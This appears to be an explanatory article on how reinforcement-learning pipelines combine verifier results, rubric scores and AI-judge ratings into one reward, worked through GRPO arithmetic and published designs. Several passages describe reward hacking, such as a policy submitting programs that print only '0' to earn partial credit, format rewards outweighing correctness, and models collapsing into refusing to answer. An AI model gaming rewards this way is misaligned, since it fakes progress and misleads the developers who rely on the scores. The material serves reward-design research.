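# Combining test results, rubric scores and AI-judge ratings into one reward for training language models

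## Why a training run needs one number

Developers who train language models by reinforcement learning often grade each answer in several ways. A program runs tests on it, an AI model marks it against written criteria, and the same or another model rates it as a whole. The training algorithm accepts only one number per answer, so developers have to combine, for example, a failed test, four out of five criteria met and a rating of 7. They usually multiply each grade by a weight and add the results.

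In reinforcement learning, a program acts, a grader scores the action, and an algorithm adjusts the program so that high-scoring actions become more frequent. Language models go through this late in development, when they can already write fluent text. The model being trained is called the *policy*. It answers a prompt one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each token at random according to probabilities that depend on all the preceding text, so the same prompt produces different answers on different tries. Each answer is called a *rollout*. The *reward* is the number the algorithm receives for a rollout, and it is the algorithm's only information about how good the rollout was.

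A rollout can be much longer than a chat reply. In *CUA-SWE* (2026), models repair software by writing code and operating the application on screen. Each rollout is a whole development episode, and a single pass or fail at the end is the training signal for every step in it.

### From a group of answers to an update

Many recent pipelines feed the reward to Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network alongside the policy to predict the expected reward, and compares each rollout's reward with that prediction. GRPO drops the second network and compares each rollout's reward with those of other rollouts for the same prompt. *DéjàQ* (2026) credits this change with making training simpler and more stable.

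One step goes like this. The algorithm takes a prompt and samples a group of G rollouts from the current policy: 64 in DeepSeekMath's experiments, 16 in those of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the work that made the method famous. Each rollout receives a reward. The algorithm computes the mean m and the standard deviation s of the G rewards, and converts each reward rᵢ into an *advantage*:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m) / s

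It then updates the policy's parameters to make rollouts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. The further an advantage is from zero, the more strongly it affects the update.

Suppose that a test suite is the only grader, that a pass earns 1 and a failure 0, and that 4 of 16 rollouts pass. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each passing rollout gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failing one −0.58. If 12 of the 16 pass, the figures become +0.58 and −1.73. A rollout's advantage thus depends on its neighbours as much as on itself, and if all 16 pass, every advantage is zero and the prompt teaches nothing. (The standard deviation here divides by G. Some implementations divide by G − 1, which shrinks all the advantages in a group by one common factor.)

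Two limits keep the update small. The first uses the ratio ρ, which is the probability of a rollout under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that produced it. The algorithm maximises the smaller of ρA, where A is the advantage, and the same product with ρ clipped to the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. Once a rollout with a positive advantage has become 1 + ε times as probable, making it more probable doesn't increase this objective. The second limit is a penalty, with a coefficient β, that grows as the policy moves away from a reference copy of itself. The advantage is still the only term that determines which rollouts count as good.

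Every token in a rollout receives the same advantage. If a rollout contains a clear explanation and one misplaced comparison operator, the update reinforces both or discourages both, with equal weight. Training can separate them only over many rollouts, where good explanations appear both with and without the bug. DeepSeekMath also tested a variant that scores each reasoning step, and *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) returns to that idea, but one reward for the whole answer remains the basic form.

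The practical reason for wanting one number is that this arithmetic needs the mean and spread of a group of rewards. A group of triples such as (pass, 0.4, 6) has no mean or spread until someone decides how the parts compare. Developers can merge the scores later in the process. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) converts each score into its own advantage and then adds the advantages together. Each rollout still ends up with one figure, because an update can raise or lower a token's probability but cannot do both.

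An older, more philosophical reason is that reinforcement learning developed alongside the computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, which holds that anything we mean by a goal can be expressed as maximising the expected sum of one numerical signal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) works out which conditions goals must meet for this to hold. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that the hypothesis excludes goals whose parts cannot be compared or measured on a common scale, and *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) disputes the claim that a single number suffices. An engineer who runs GRPO adopts the hypothesis in practice, whether or not anyone on the team believes it.

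### Where the scores come from

For several years the reward usually came from a *reward model*, a network that developers trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. *Tulu 3* (2024) kept the rest of the setup but replaced the reward model with a *verifier*, a program that returns pass or fail, and called the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A correct answer earned 10 and anything else 0. The training set held about 30,000 prompts, half of them mathematics problems with known answers and half requests with constraints that a program can check. The gains were modest. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the 8-billion-parameter model went from 84.3% to 87.6%, while the 70-billion-parameter model stayed at 93.5%.

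DeepSeek-R1 made a much stronger case a few months later. Its developers graded mathematics by comparing the final answer with the known one and code by running test cases, and they trained with GRPO. During training, one of their models improved from 15.6% to 77.9% accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. They did not use neural reward models for reasoning tasks because, they argued, a policy learns to exploit them in large-scale training. They also rewarded the policy for putting its reasoning between the prescribed tags, so even this simple design had two scores to combine, which they added with equal weight.

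Verifiers work only when an answer can be checked, and no test suite can grade advice to a patient with chest pain. The simplest substitute is a *holistic rating*, in which a second language model, the *judge*, reads the answer and gives it a score, for example from 1 to 10. A *rubric* takes more preparation. It lists weighted criteria for the particular prompt, and the judge marks each one as met or not met. The rubric score is the share of the available points that the answer earns. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces how rubrics moved from evaluation into training. It reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for the 5,000 conversations in the medical benchmark HealthBench. Few developers can pay experts to write criteria for every training prompt, so many have a language model write the rubrics.

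In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used rubrics to give each answer a single reward, covering about 40,000 questions in medicine and science, and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on those rewards with GRPO. Their best variant beat training on a 1-to-10 rating given without a rubric by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on a multiple-choice science test, in relative terms. That variant showed the judge the rubric and asked for one overall rating. This result is therefore good evidence for giving a judge written criteria, but weaker evidence for adding up marks for each criterion.

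*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) describes rewards learned from preferences as flexible but fuzzy, and verifiable rewards as exact but limited to few domains. Rubrics fall between the two, and the categories overlap. Gunjal and colleagues note that RLVR is a rubric with one criterion, which a program checks. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), a program checks some criteria, a judge scores others, and the results are combined into one reward in the same GRPO loop. A developer who trains a model to write code and explain it has good reason to use a verifier, a rubric and a holistic rating together.

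### The weighted sum, and what can go wrong with it

Call the scores r₁ to rₙ. The standard way to merge them is the *weighted sum*:

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Developers usually fix the weights w₁ to wₙ before training, and R is the reward that GRPO receives. Liu and colleagues describe weighting objectives by importance as common practice. A rubric score is already a weighted sum over criteria, so adding it to a test result puts one weighted sum inside another, and different people often choose the two sets of weights.

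R is a stand-in for the true quality of an answer, which the developers cannot compute. Training raises R, but it improves quality only to the extent that the two agree. *Reward hacking* occurs when the policy raises the measured reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure, or while making it worse. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition. Under that definition, a true reward function and its stand-in (the "proxy") are hackable if there are two policies that they rank in opposite order. An optimiser that moves from the policy with the lower proxy reward to the one with the higher then lowers the true reward. Everyday usage is slightly broader and includes cases where the proxy reward rises while true quality stays the same.

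Their example is a cleaning robot that earns a fixed amount for each room it cleans, so its reward is a weighted sum over rooms. Suppose the owner values a clean attic at 1, a clean bedroom at 1.5 and a clean kitchen at 3, but the reward counts each room as 1. The robot then earns 2 for cleaning the attic and bedroom and 1 for cleaning only the kitchen, while the owner values these outcomes at 2.5 and 3. The reward includes every room, but its wrong weights reverse the owner's ranking. In another version, the owner values all three rooms equally but the reward omits the bedroom and kitchen, so a robot that cleans only the attic outscores one that cleans the other two rooms.

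Skalse and colleagues also prove that if the robot may follow any policy, including randomised ones, every pair of reward functions is hackable unless the two rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. The theorem shows that hacking is possible, but it can't be used to predict whether a particular training run, which visits only a few of the possible policies, will find the bad ones. Skalse and colleagues call their definition of hackability conservative.

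Reward hacking can exploit flaws in the scoring rule or bugs in the environment, such as a gap that lets an agent bypass the task. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) makes this distinction but says the boundary is fuzzy. Rubric-based rewards can also be hacked, since a rubric gives the reward more structure but the reward is still a proxy (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

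### Four answers to one request

Suppose a user asks for a function that merges overlapping date ranges and an explanation of how it works. A test suite checks the code. A rubric gives the explanation 2 points for a correct account of the method and 1 point each for stating the running time, showing an example of use and describing what happens with empty input. A judge also rates the whole answer from 1 to 10. The policy produces four rollouts.

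| Rollout | Tests | Rubric score | Judge's rating | Advantage, tests alone | Advantage, rubric alone | Advantage, rating alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | pass | 0.4 | 6 | +1.00 | −0.51 | −0.28 |
| B | fail | 1.0 | 9 | −1.00 | +1.52 | +1.39 |
| C | pass | 0.6 | 7 | +1.00 | +0.17 | +0.28 |
| D | fail | 0.2 | 4 | −1.00 | −1.18 | −1.39 |

The last three columns apply the GRPO formula to one score at a time, counting a pass as 1 and a failure as 0. C is above the group's average on every score and D is below it on every score, but A and B are above it on some scores and below it on others. Training on the tests alone would reinforce A, which has working code and a thin explanation, and suppress B, which has a complete, well-presented explanation of code that does not work. Training on the rubric or the rating alone would suppress A and reinforce B more than any of the others.

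Any weighted sum with positive weights ranks C above A, because C matches A on the tests and beats it on the other two scores, and ranks D last. B can come first, second or third, depending on the weights. GRPO compares each rollout's total with the group's mean, so B's total also helps determine whether the update makes A more or less likely.

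## Scoring an answer with a test, a rubric and a judge

Rollout B scored 0 on its tests because the suite is scored as a single pass or fail. Suppose the suite has ten tests and B's code fails only the one in which a date range ends on the day the next begins. Scoring by the share of tests passed would have given B 0.9. Rubric scores and judges' ratings depend on similar choices, all of which developers make before they weight the scores against each other.

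### Exact answers and test suites

The simplest verifier compares the policy's final answer with a stored one. It first has to find the policy's answer, so training prompts often include an instruction to put it in a box. It also needs a rule for whether 1.5 and 3/2 are the same number. *Abstain-R1* (2026) uses a symbolic mathematics tool for the comparison. Many evaluations use a language model instead, which makes that model a judge even if the pipeline's documentation calls it something else. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) points out that such models make mistakes even in mathematics, sometimes accepting long answers that are wrong.

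An exact match also ignores everything outside the boxed answer, so a policy can reach the right number through an invalid step and still earn full marks. Chen and colleagues describe work that adds rubric criteria to penalise such steps.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, start from the fact that tests can prove a program wrong but cannot prove it right. A pass therefore means only that these particular tests found no bug. A failure leaves more room for choice, as B's single failed test shows:

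| Scoring rule | B's score if the failed test runs second | B's score if it runs last |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 0 | 0 |
| Share of all tests passed | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Share passed before the first failure | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| That share, squared | 0.01 | 0.81 |

Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RefineRL*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on competitive-programming problems under three of these rules, leaving out the share of all tests passed. Before training, the model solved 55.2% of a set of early-2025 problems from the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench. Pass-or-fail training raised this only to 55.4%. Rewarding the share of tests passed before the first failure raised it to 59.9%, and squaring that share raised it to 61.6%. They attribute the small gain from pass-or-fail training to problems so hard that no rollout passes every test. The whole group then scores 0, and the model learns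 nothing from it. Squaring makes later tests worth more than earlier ones (with ten tests, the first adds 0.01 and the last 0.19), which they intended to discourage programs that handle only the easy cases at the front. A drawback is that the score then depends on the order of the tests.

Partial credit can also teach a model to submit programs that don't attempt the problem. *Agnostics* (2025) reports an experiment in which correct code earned 1, and code that ran without an error but printed the wrong output earned 0.2. The policy learned to collect the 0.2, often by announcing a "draft" and submitting a program that ignored the problem, such as one that printed only "0". Although it had trained on problems in the programming language Lua, it did worse on Lua problems than a sister model trained on Fortran.

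Suppose that, under GRPO, one rollout in 16 prints "0" and earns a reward of 0.2, while the other 15 crash. The one that prints gets an advantage of +3.87. A lone correct program with a reward of 1 among 15 failures gets the same advantage, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference between 0.2 and 1. The 0.2 reward has a small effect only in groups where another rollout does better.

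*SecureCodeRL* (2026) sets its steps even higher. A program earns 0.2 if it parses, 0.4 if it also runs without an error and 0.6 if it prints anything. Passing half the tests earns 0.8. The steps are meant to move a weak policy past programs that crash or print nothing, but a program that only prints "0" already earns three fifths of the maximum. Under the rules that Fu and colleagues compared, a program earns nothing until it passes at least one test.

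### Wrong answers and "I don't know"

A 0/1 verifier gives a confident wrong answer the same score as "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* proves that abstaining is never the best strategy on benchmarks with binary grading, because a guess might be right. A training reward with the same scores gives a policy the same reason to guess.

Let a correct answer earn c, a wrong one w and "I don't know" a. If the policy has probability p of being right, answering earns pc + (1 − p)w on average. That exceeds a when

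p > (a − w) / (c − w)

so the three scores together fix how sure the policy has to be before answering pays.

| Correct | "I don't know" | Wrong | Answering pays if the chance of being right exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 50% |
| 1 | 0 | −3 | 75% |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 75% |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | (answering always pays) |

The rule that gives −1 for a wrong answer comes from TruthRL, a training method. *TIAR* (2026) criticizes this rule for fixing the threshold at 50% for every question, however hard, and proposes an abstention score that changes with the policy's measured accuracy. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) keeps 1 and −1 for right and wrong answers but makes the score for "I don't know" tunable.

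The two 75% rules come from *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), which states them in prompts and does not train on them. They are the same rule on different scales, since adding 3 to each score in the first and dividing by 4 gives the second. If either rule were the only reward, GRPO would compute the same advantages, because it subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. But in a weighted sum with a rubric score, the rule scored from −3 to 1 would count four times as much as the one scored from 0 to 1 at the same weight.

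On answerable questions, *Abstain-R1* penalises "I don't know" more heavily than an error, to stop the policy from refusing problems that it could solve. On unanswerable ones, abstaining earns 0.3, or 1 if the policy also correctly explains what information is missing. The scheme needs training data already labelled as answerable or unanswerable.

If the reward for abstaining is too high, a model can learn to stop answering most problems. Bottman and Oblomkov trained a small model that got about 70% of grade-school mathematics problems right when it answered. It received a reward of b for saying "I don't know" and r for a correct answer, so the break-even point was b = 0.7r. They ran this setting and six others with the same structure, on logic and code, and counted a model as collapsed if it answered at most 20% of held-out problems. No model collapsed when the expected reward for an attempt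 exceeded the reward for abstaining, but models did collapse when the reward for abstaining was sufficiently larger. These runs used a variant of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation, and Bottman and Oblomkov note that dividing by it moves the threshold.

### Points, penalties and two rubric formulas

In HealthBench, physicians wrote the rubric criteria and could give each one between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for things an answer should not do. *PanCanBench* (2026), a benchmark on pancreatic cancer, gives its rubric writers the same range and tells them to set points by clinical and informational importance, write each item as a complete sentence and avoid partial credit where they can. These instructions still leave the numbers to individual judgement. *GAPS* (2025) criticises HealthBench for giving no transparent reason for ranking one element above another.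 *GAPS* has an interest in making this criticism because it introduces a competing benchmark, with rubrics generated from clinical guidelines, but the criticism is fair.

Two common formulas turn the marked criteria into a score. In what follows, P is the total of all positive points and N is the absolute value of the total negative points. The *signed formula* adds up the points of every criterion that the answer meets, including the negative ones, divides by P and clips the result to the range 0–1. The *avoidance formula*, which Mahmoud and colleagues use, awards the absolute value of each negative criterion that the answer avoids and divides by P + N.

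*OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) gives the signed formula in pseudocode and includes a HealthBench rubric it can be applied to. A clinician reports that a haemophilia patient is still bleeding into a joint after treatment with clotting factor, and that the patient's blood pressure is falling. An answer earns 10 points for telling the clinician, within its first two sentences, to call for help, 7 for mentioning fluid resuscitation and 8 for giving a specific dose of clotting factor. It loses 10 if it never directs the clinician to emergency help. P is therefore 25 and N is 10.

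| Answer | Points | Points ÷ 25 | Signed formula | Avoidance formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call for help at once, nothing else | 10 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Fluids and dose, no call for help | 5 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| Call for help near the end, nothing else | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.29 |
| Fluids only, no call for help | −3 | −0.12 | 0 | 0.20 |
| None of these | −10 | −0.40 | 0 | 0 |

The answer with fluids only is the one that Ravichandran and colleagues' own product gave. The other rows are hypothetical.

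Before clipping, the two formulas rank the answers to a prompt in the same order. If S is the number of points in the table's second column, the signed formula gives S/P and the avoidance formula gives (S + N)/(P + N), so each is a shifted and rescaled version of the other. If the rubric were the only score, GRPO would compute the same advantages from either. Clipping breaks this equivalence because it ties the last three answers at 0 under the signed formula. If a group contained only answers like these, the policy would learn nothing from the difference between a late call for help and none.

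Accounts of HealthBench differ on when scores are clipped. Ravichandran and colleagues clip the score of each response. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), which says it follows the official protocol, allows negative scores for individual conversations and clips only the final average. *InclusionMed* (2026) does the same for the related HealthBench Professional. The choice changes the benchmark result. Scores of −0.4 and 0.6 average 0.1 if you clip at the end and 0.3 if you clip first. Anyone who uses the benchmark's formula as a reward also has to decide whether a terrible answer should get a lower reward than a bad one.

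The formulas also set zero at different points. If the negative criterion had penalised a harmful recommendation, an empty reply would avoid it and score 10/35, or 0.29, under the avoidance formula, but 0 under the signed one. This 0.29 offset cancels out when GRPO subtracts the group's mean, but not if a later rule rewards only rubric scores above a fixed threshold.

The points on a single rubric entry can also understate how much a criterion matters. This rubric rewards an answer for opening with the emergency call and penalizes an answer for omitting it, so the two answers differ by 20 points out of a possible spread of 35. That is twice the 10 points of the largest single entry.

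Negative weights can also cause mistakes, because some are attached to criteria that describe a fault and others to criteria that describe its absence. One sample rubric from Gunjal and colleagues gives −1 to a criterion that begins "Does not mention the risks", which an answer meets by leaving something out. Another gives −1 to "The answer must not incorrectly assume" a certain fact about solubility, which a good answer meets. The signed formula, applied literally, would penalize correct answers for meeting that second criterion. Gunjal and colleagues say that their reward phrases such criteria positively and gives them positive weights, which amounts to the avoidance formula. The datasets that Mahmoud and colleagues trained on had no negative weights, so both formulas reduce to the share of points earned.

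### What the judge is asked, and what it sees

A judge can return several kinds of number. For a holistic rating without a rubric, Gunjal and colleagues asked for an integer from 1 to 10 and explained only the ends of the scale, 1 as very poor and 10 as excellent. The judge had no guidance on what separates a 6 from a 7, or on how to rate an honest refusal. Adding guidance does not necessarily lead to good ratings of refusals. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that the 10-point guide for WildBench, a benchmark built from real user conversations, implies a lower score for "I don't know" than for a fair answer with minor fabrications. Training on such ratings would reward guessing, as training with a 0/1 verifier would.

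Developers can also ask the judge a yes/no question and compute a score from the probabilities it assigns to "Yes" and "No". Inference software reports these as natural logarithms. If "Yes" has a log-probability of −0.22 and "No" has one of −1.61, the probabilities are 0.80 and 0.20, and the score is 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.20) = 0.80. This can separate two rollouts that would both have received a written "Yes". However, the score reflects how confident the judge is in "Yes", so 0.80 doesn't mean that the answer meets 80% of the criterion. The method also requires access to the judge's token probabilities.

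The information a judge receives can matter as much as the scale. Gunjal and colleagues trained policies on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and scored them on 1,000 others. The policy scored 23.9% when the judge saw only the question and the answer during training, and 31.7% when the judge also saw a reference answer. Replacing the reference answer with a rubric that a language model had written from it raised the score to 35.9%, slightly above the 34.8% reached with physicians' rubrics. Rubrics written without a reference answer gave 32.0%. The paper describes even this weakest rubric variant as significantly better than the bare reference answer, which overstates a gap of 0.3 points. Most of the improvement came from giving the judge expert information, and a smaller part came from arranging that information as criteria.

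### Rubrics as Rewards: one mark per criterion or one overall

Gunjal and colleagues wanted to know whether a program should add up the marks or the judge should do it. In *explicit aggregation*, the judge decides for each criterion whether the answer meets it, and the reward is

r = (w₁c₁ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + … + wₖ)

where each c is 1 or 0. In *implicit aggregation*, the judge reads the whole rubric, with a label for the importance of each criterion, and returns one rating from 1 to 10, which the pipeline rescales to 0–1. Nobody chooses numerical weights in the implicit version, but nobody can inspect them either. The judge's prompt says to consider all the criteria holistically and to give a lower score to a response that violates several of them.

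For each question, a language model wrote 7 to 20 criteria, labeled each one Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall, and gave it a number of points. The researchers did not use those points. They set the explicit weights by hand, assigning 1.0 to Essential, 0.7 to Important, 0.3 to Optional and 0.9 to Pitfall.

One of their sample rubrics, for a question about a patient with severe metabolic acidosis, has two Essential criteria, three Important ones, one Optional and one Pitfall. Replacing the model's own points with the hand-set weights raises the Pitfall criterion's share of the total from 4% (1 of 23) to 17% (0.9 of 5.3). One of the Essential criteria is a safe dose of sodium bicarbonate for the first four hours. The rubric writer is told that without an Essential item "the response is invalid", yet under the hand-set weights an answer that omits the dose and meets every other criterion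 earns 4.3/5.3, or 0.81.

The main experiments used Qwen2.5-7B as the policy, 16 rollouts per prompt and GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The comparison included the base model, its instruction-tuned version and three other rewards:

- *Direct-Likert*, a rating from 1 to 10 with neither rubric nor reference answer;
- *Reference-Likert*, the same rating made against a reference answer;
- *RaR-Predefined*, explicit aggregation over four generic criteria, such as concision and factual correctness, with equal weights for every prompt.

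Implicit aggregation did best overall. It produced the relative gains over Direct-Likert that Gunjal and colleagues report in their abstract, up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on the science test GPQA-Diamond. A 7% relative gain would raise an accuracy of 35% to about 37.5%. Its advantage over Reference-Likert was small but consistent. The generic criteria did worse than the prompt-specific ones because, according to the paper, they missed what each question specifically required. Both methods with prompt-specific rubrics beat the base and instruction-tuned models.

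GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench answers in the final evaluation, so a policy that had only learned to produce answers GPT-4o-mini rates highly would have scored higher there too. This is less of a concern for GPQA-Diamond, which has known correct options. The rubric's benefit also varied with the judge. When the researchers repeated the medical training with other judges, the rubric raised the policy's score from 22.0% to 26.7% with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, but only from 24.9% to 25.0% with the 14-billion-parameter version.

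Weighting criteria by importance label showed no clear benefit in a test on HealthBench. A policy trained using rubrics without the labels scored 38.8%, compared with 37.2% with them. Removing the Pitfall criteria did not change the score, and keeping only the Essential ones lowered it to 34.9%, which suggests that covering more aspects of an answer helped. These are single figures from small runs, and what looks like a very similar configuration scored 35.9% elsewhere in the paper, so a difference of a point or two may be noise. Gunjal and colleagues call fixed weighted sums potentially brittle but easier to interpret, and say the choice depends on the application.

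### Robust Rubric Rewards: a different grader for each criterion

A single rubric often mixes criteria that a program could check with criteria that need a reader. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, from researchers at Huawei, separates the two kinds for models that answer questions about images. The final answer there may be a number or a clock time, while other criteria cover what the model identified in reaching it.

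Each criterion has a description, a label (essential or additional), a weight and a reference. If a program can check the criterion, it also has a tag naming that program. For a tagged criterion, a language model acts as an *extractor*. It pulls the relevant value, such as a time or the coordinates of a box, from the answer and passes it to the program, which compares it with the target. The extractor is not given the target, so it cannot copy the correct value from it when the answer lacks one. For an untagged criterion, the same model acts as a judge. It is given the reference text and scores the answer 0, 0.5 or 1. The model is not given the image in either role, because it might then work out the solution itself and credit the policy with something the policy never wrote.

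The program must check a value taken from the answer, not the extractor's opinion. Otherwise, a rubric writer could turn "the man in the red hat stands to the left of the bicycle" into a true-or-false field, let the extractor fill it in, and call the result verified. In the data used to train the grading model, 61% of the criteria had a programmatic check.

The researchers tested these precautions with 1,000 deliberately defective answers. The grading model wrongly gave credit to 11.5% of the answers that contained reasoning but no final choice. That rate rose to 14.1% when the model could see the image and to 15.7% when it could see the targets.

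Recombining the scores takes three steps. The first stretches each criterion's scores within the group of rollouts. Text comparison might give three rollouts 0.92, 0.95 and 0.98, which are nearly useless for ranking them. All three are above the pass mark of 0.5, so the method spreads them over the upper half of the scale, as 0.5, 0.75 and 1. If all the scores are below the pass mark, it spreads them over the lower half, so a group of failures cannot produce a perfect score. The second step takes the weighted sum. The third is a *gate*, a rule that counts one score only if another passes a threshold. The reward becomes 0 if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, if two or more score at least 0.5 but less than 1, or if the answer loops or mixes languages. Under this rule, the acidosis answer without its safe dose would get a reward of 0 instead of 0.81.

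Because the gate uses the stretched scores, whether a rollout passes can depend heavily on the other rollouts' scores. Suppose a rollout scores 0.92 on two essential criteria. If every other rollout also scores 0.92 on them, both scores become 1 and the rollout passes. If the others all score 0.98, both scores become 0.5 and the same answer gets a total reward of 0.

On 15 image-and-text benchmarks, the method beat ordinary RLVR with each of three training sets. Its average scores were 77.7, 78.1 and 78.2, compared with 76.4, 76.4 and 77.4 for RLVR and 73.5 for the model before training. For both methods, the researchers reported the checkpoint with the best average on those same benchmarks, which inflates the absolute scores of both. The comparison changes the criteria, the graders, the stretching and the gate together, so the extra 0.8 to 1.7 points cannot be attributed to any one of them.

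## What published training pipelines add together

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* adds together the scores from a program's checks and a judge's marks for the same answer. Some developers use both kinds of grader but never add their scores. They send mathematics problems to the program and requests for a poem to the judge, so each answer gets a score from only one of them. The two arrangements are easy to confuse because a list of the rewards used to train a model looks the same for both.

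Adding scores for the same answer sets an *exchange rate* between them, which is how much of one score makes up for losing one unit of another. If the tests have a weight of 2 and the rubric a weight of 1, a pass is worth twice as much as a perfect rubric score. If the tests are used for some kinds of prompt and the rubric for others, there is no exchange rate, because no answer gets both scores. The prompts still change the same parameters, so training on four coding problems for every writing request favours coding, though the reward formula doesn't show this.

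### From one grader per question to a sum

DeepSeek's reports on its reward design show both arrangements. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the type of question determines the grader. Rules check mathematics answers that the model being trained puts in a box, and test cases check solutions to programming problems. A reward model grades everything else. If a free-form reference answer exists, the reward model checks whether the response matches it. For creative writing, it receives only the question and the response. Each question goes to one grader, so this design needs no weights to combine scores.

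DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained from the V3 base model by reinforcement learning alone, did add scores: one for a right answer and one for putting the reasoning between the prescribed tags, with equal weight. If each is worth 1, the possible totals are:

| | Reasoning inside the tags | No tags |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 2 | 1 |
| Wrong answer | 1 | 0 |

An unweighted sum of accuracy and format rewards gives a wrong answer in the right format the same score as a right answer in the wrong format, even if nobody at DeepSeek considered the two equally good.

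Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking*, describe this unweighted sum of correctness and format as common. They say the format term encourages the policy to reason and lets the checker distinguish the final answer from a number that appears in the reasoning. If the checker looks for the answer only inside the tags, the top right cell of the table becomes 0, because a correct answer outside them counts as no answer.

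Format can also dominate the update when problems are hard. Suppose that none of 16 rollouts is right and 4 have the tags. Those 4 get an advantage of +1.73, the same as 4 right answers among 16 would get if correctness were the only score. The update therefore reinforces the format as strongly as it would reinforce those right answers, but the policy learns no mathematics from that prompt. Ackermann and colleagues propose a training method that penalises steep gradients, and report that, among other benefits, it keeps the policy from focusing too much on format under rule-based mathematics rewards.

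DeepSeek also tried scoring intermediate steps but gave it up. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts the reasons given in the R1 report. DeepSeek found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. It also argued that using a model to reward steps inevitably leads to reward hacking and requires another pipeline to retrain the reward model. So both terms in R1-Zero's sum apply to a complete answer.

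Many groups then tried to reproduce R1. According to *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of those attempts, some rewarded only accuracy while others added a term for length. Yu and colleagues subtract a penalty that grows linearly once a response exceeds a set maximum length. Yeo and colleagues use a cosine curve that favours short reasoning when the answer is right and long reasoning when it is wrong.

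The second design's reward uses both accuracy and length, but the effect of extra tokens depends on whether the answer is right. A weighted sum of an accuracy score and a length score couldn't do this, because a fixed weight on length would push right and wrong answers in the same direction.

### Both arrangements in one training stage

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) assigns different graders to different prompts and uses several scores for some prompts. DeepSeek first trained a separate specialist model for each of several domains, including mathematics, programming and agentic search, in which a model looks things up over many steps. It used the specialists to generate training data for one general model, then trained that model further in a single reinforcement learning stage that mixed reasoning, agent tasks and general requests. DeepSeek says mixing these tasks balances performance across domains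 and avoids the forgetting that often occurs when a model trains on one domain after another.

For reasoning and agent prompts, the reward combines a rule-based score for the outcome, a length penalty, and a reward for language consistency. For general prompts, a judge scores the answer against a rubric written for that prompt. The reward therefore weighs correctness against brevity, but it doesn't weigh mathematics against creative writing because they are scored on separate prompts.

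DeepSeek doesn't give that rate. Its GRPO formula starts from one outcome reward per answer, so the three parts have already been combined by then, but the description gives neither their weights nor the rule for combining them. The omission matters because the term "length penalty" doesn't specify a rate, and a small difference in the rate can change which answer gets the higher reward. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and each thousand tokens over the limit subtracts 0.1. A right answer that runs 10,000 tokens over then ties with a wrong answer that stays within the limit. If each thousand tokens subtracted 0.02 instead, they would tie at 50,000 tokens over.

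To study longer thinking, DeepSeek trained a variant of the model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, only on reasoning data and with a reduced length penalty.

To train search agents, DeepSeek built questions with answers it could verify, then added examples from its existing helpfulness data. It wrote rubrics covering several aspects of quality and had a judge score responses against them. DeepSeek calls this a "hybrid approach" that optimises for factual reliability and practical helpfulness, but it doesn't specify which responses the judge scored. The judge may have scored only responses to the added examples, while a verifier checked the rest. Or it may have scored answers to the verifiable questions too, in which case each of those answers would have two grades and DeepSeek would have needed a rule for adding them. An outsider would have to see the code or the data to find out.

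When a formula doesn't show priorities, the mix of prompts gives some indication of them. DeepSeek lists 50,275 search tasks, 24,667 coding tasks, 5,908 tasks for an agent that runs code in a notebook, and 4,417 general agent tasks. If training sampled every task equally often, search would supply 59% of the agent prompts and general tasks 5%, but DeepSeek may have sampled some kinds more often than others.

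Differences in reward range can also give some kinds of prompt more weight than others. DeepSeek-V3.2's version of GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward but does not divide by the standard deviation. If a judge scored one kind of prompt from 0 to 10 and a verifier scored another from 0 to 1, the same pattern of results would produce advantages ten times as large on the judged prompts.

### DeepSeek-V4 puts the weights on teachers

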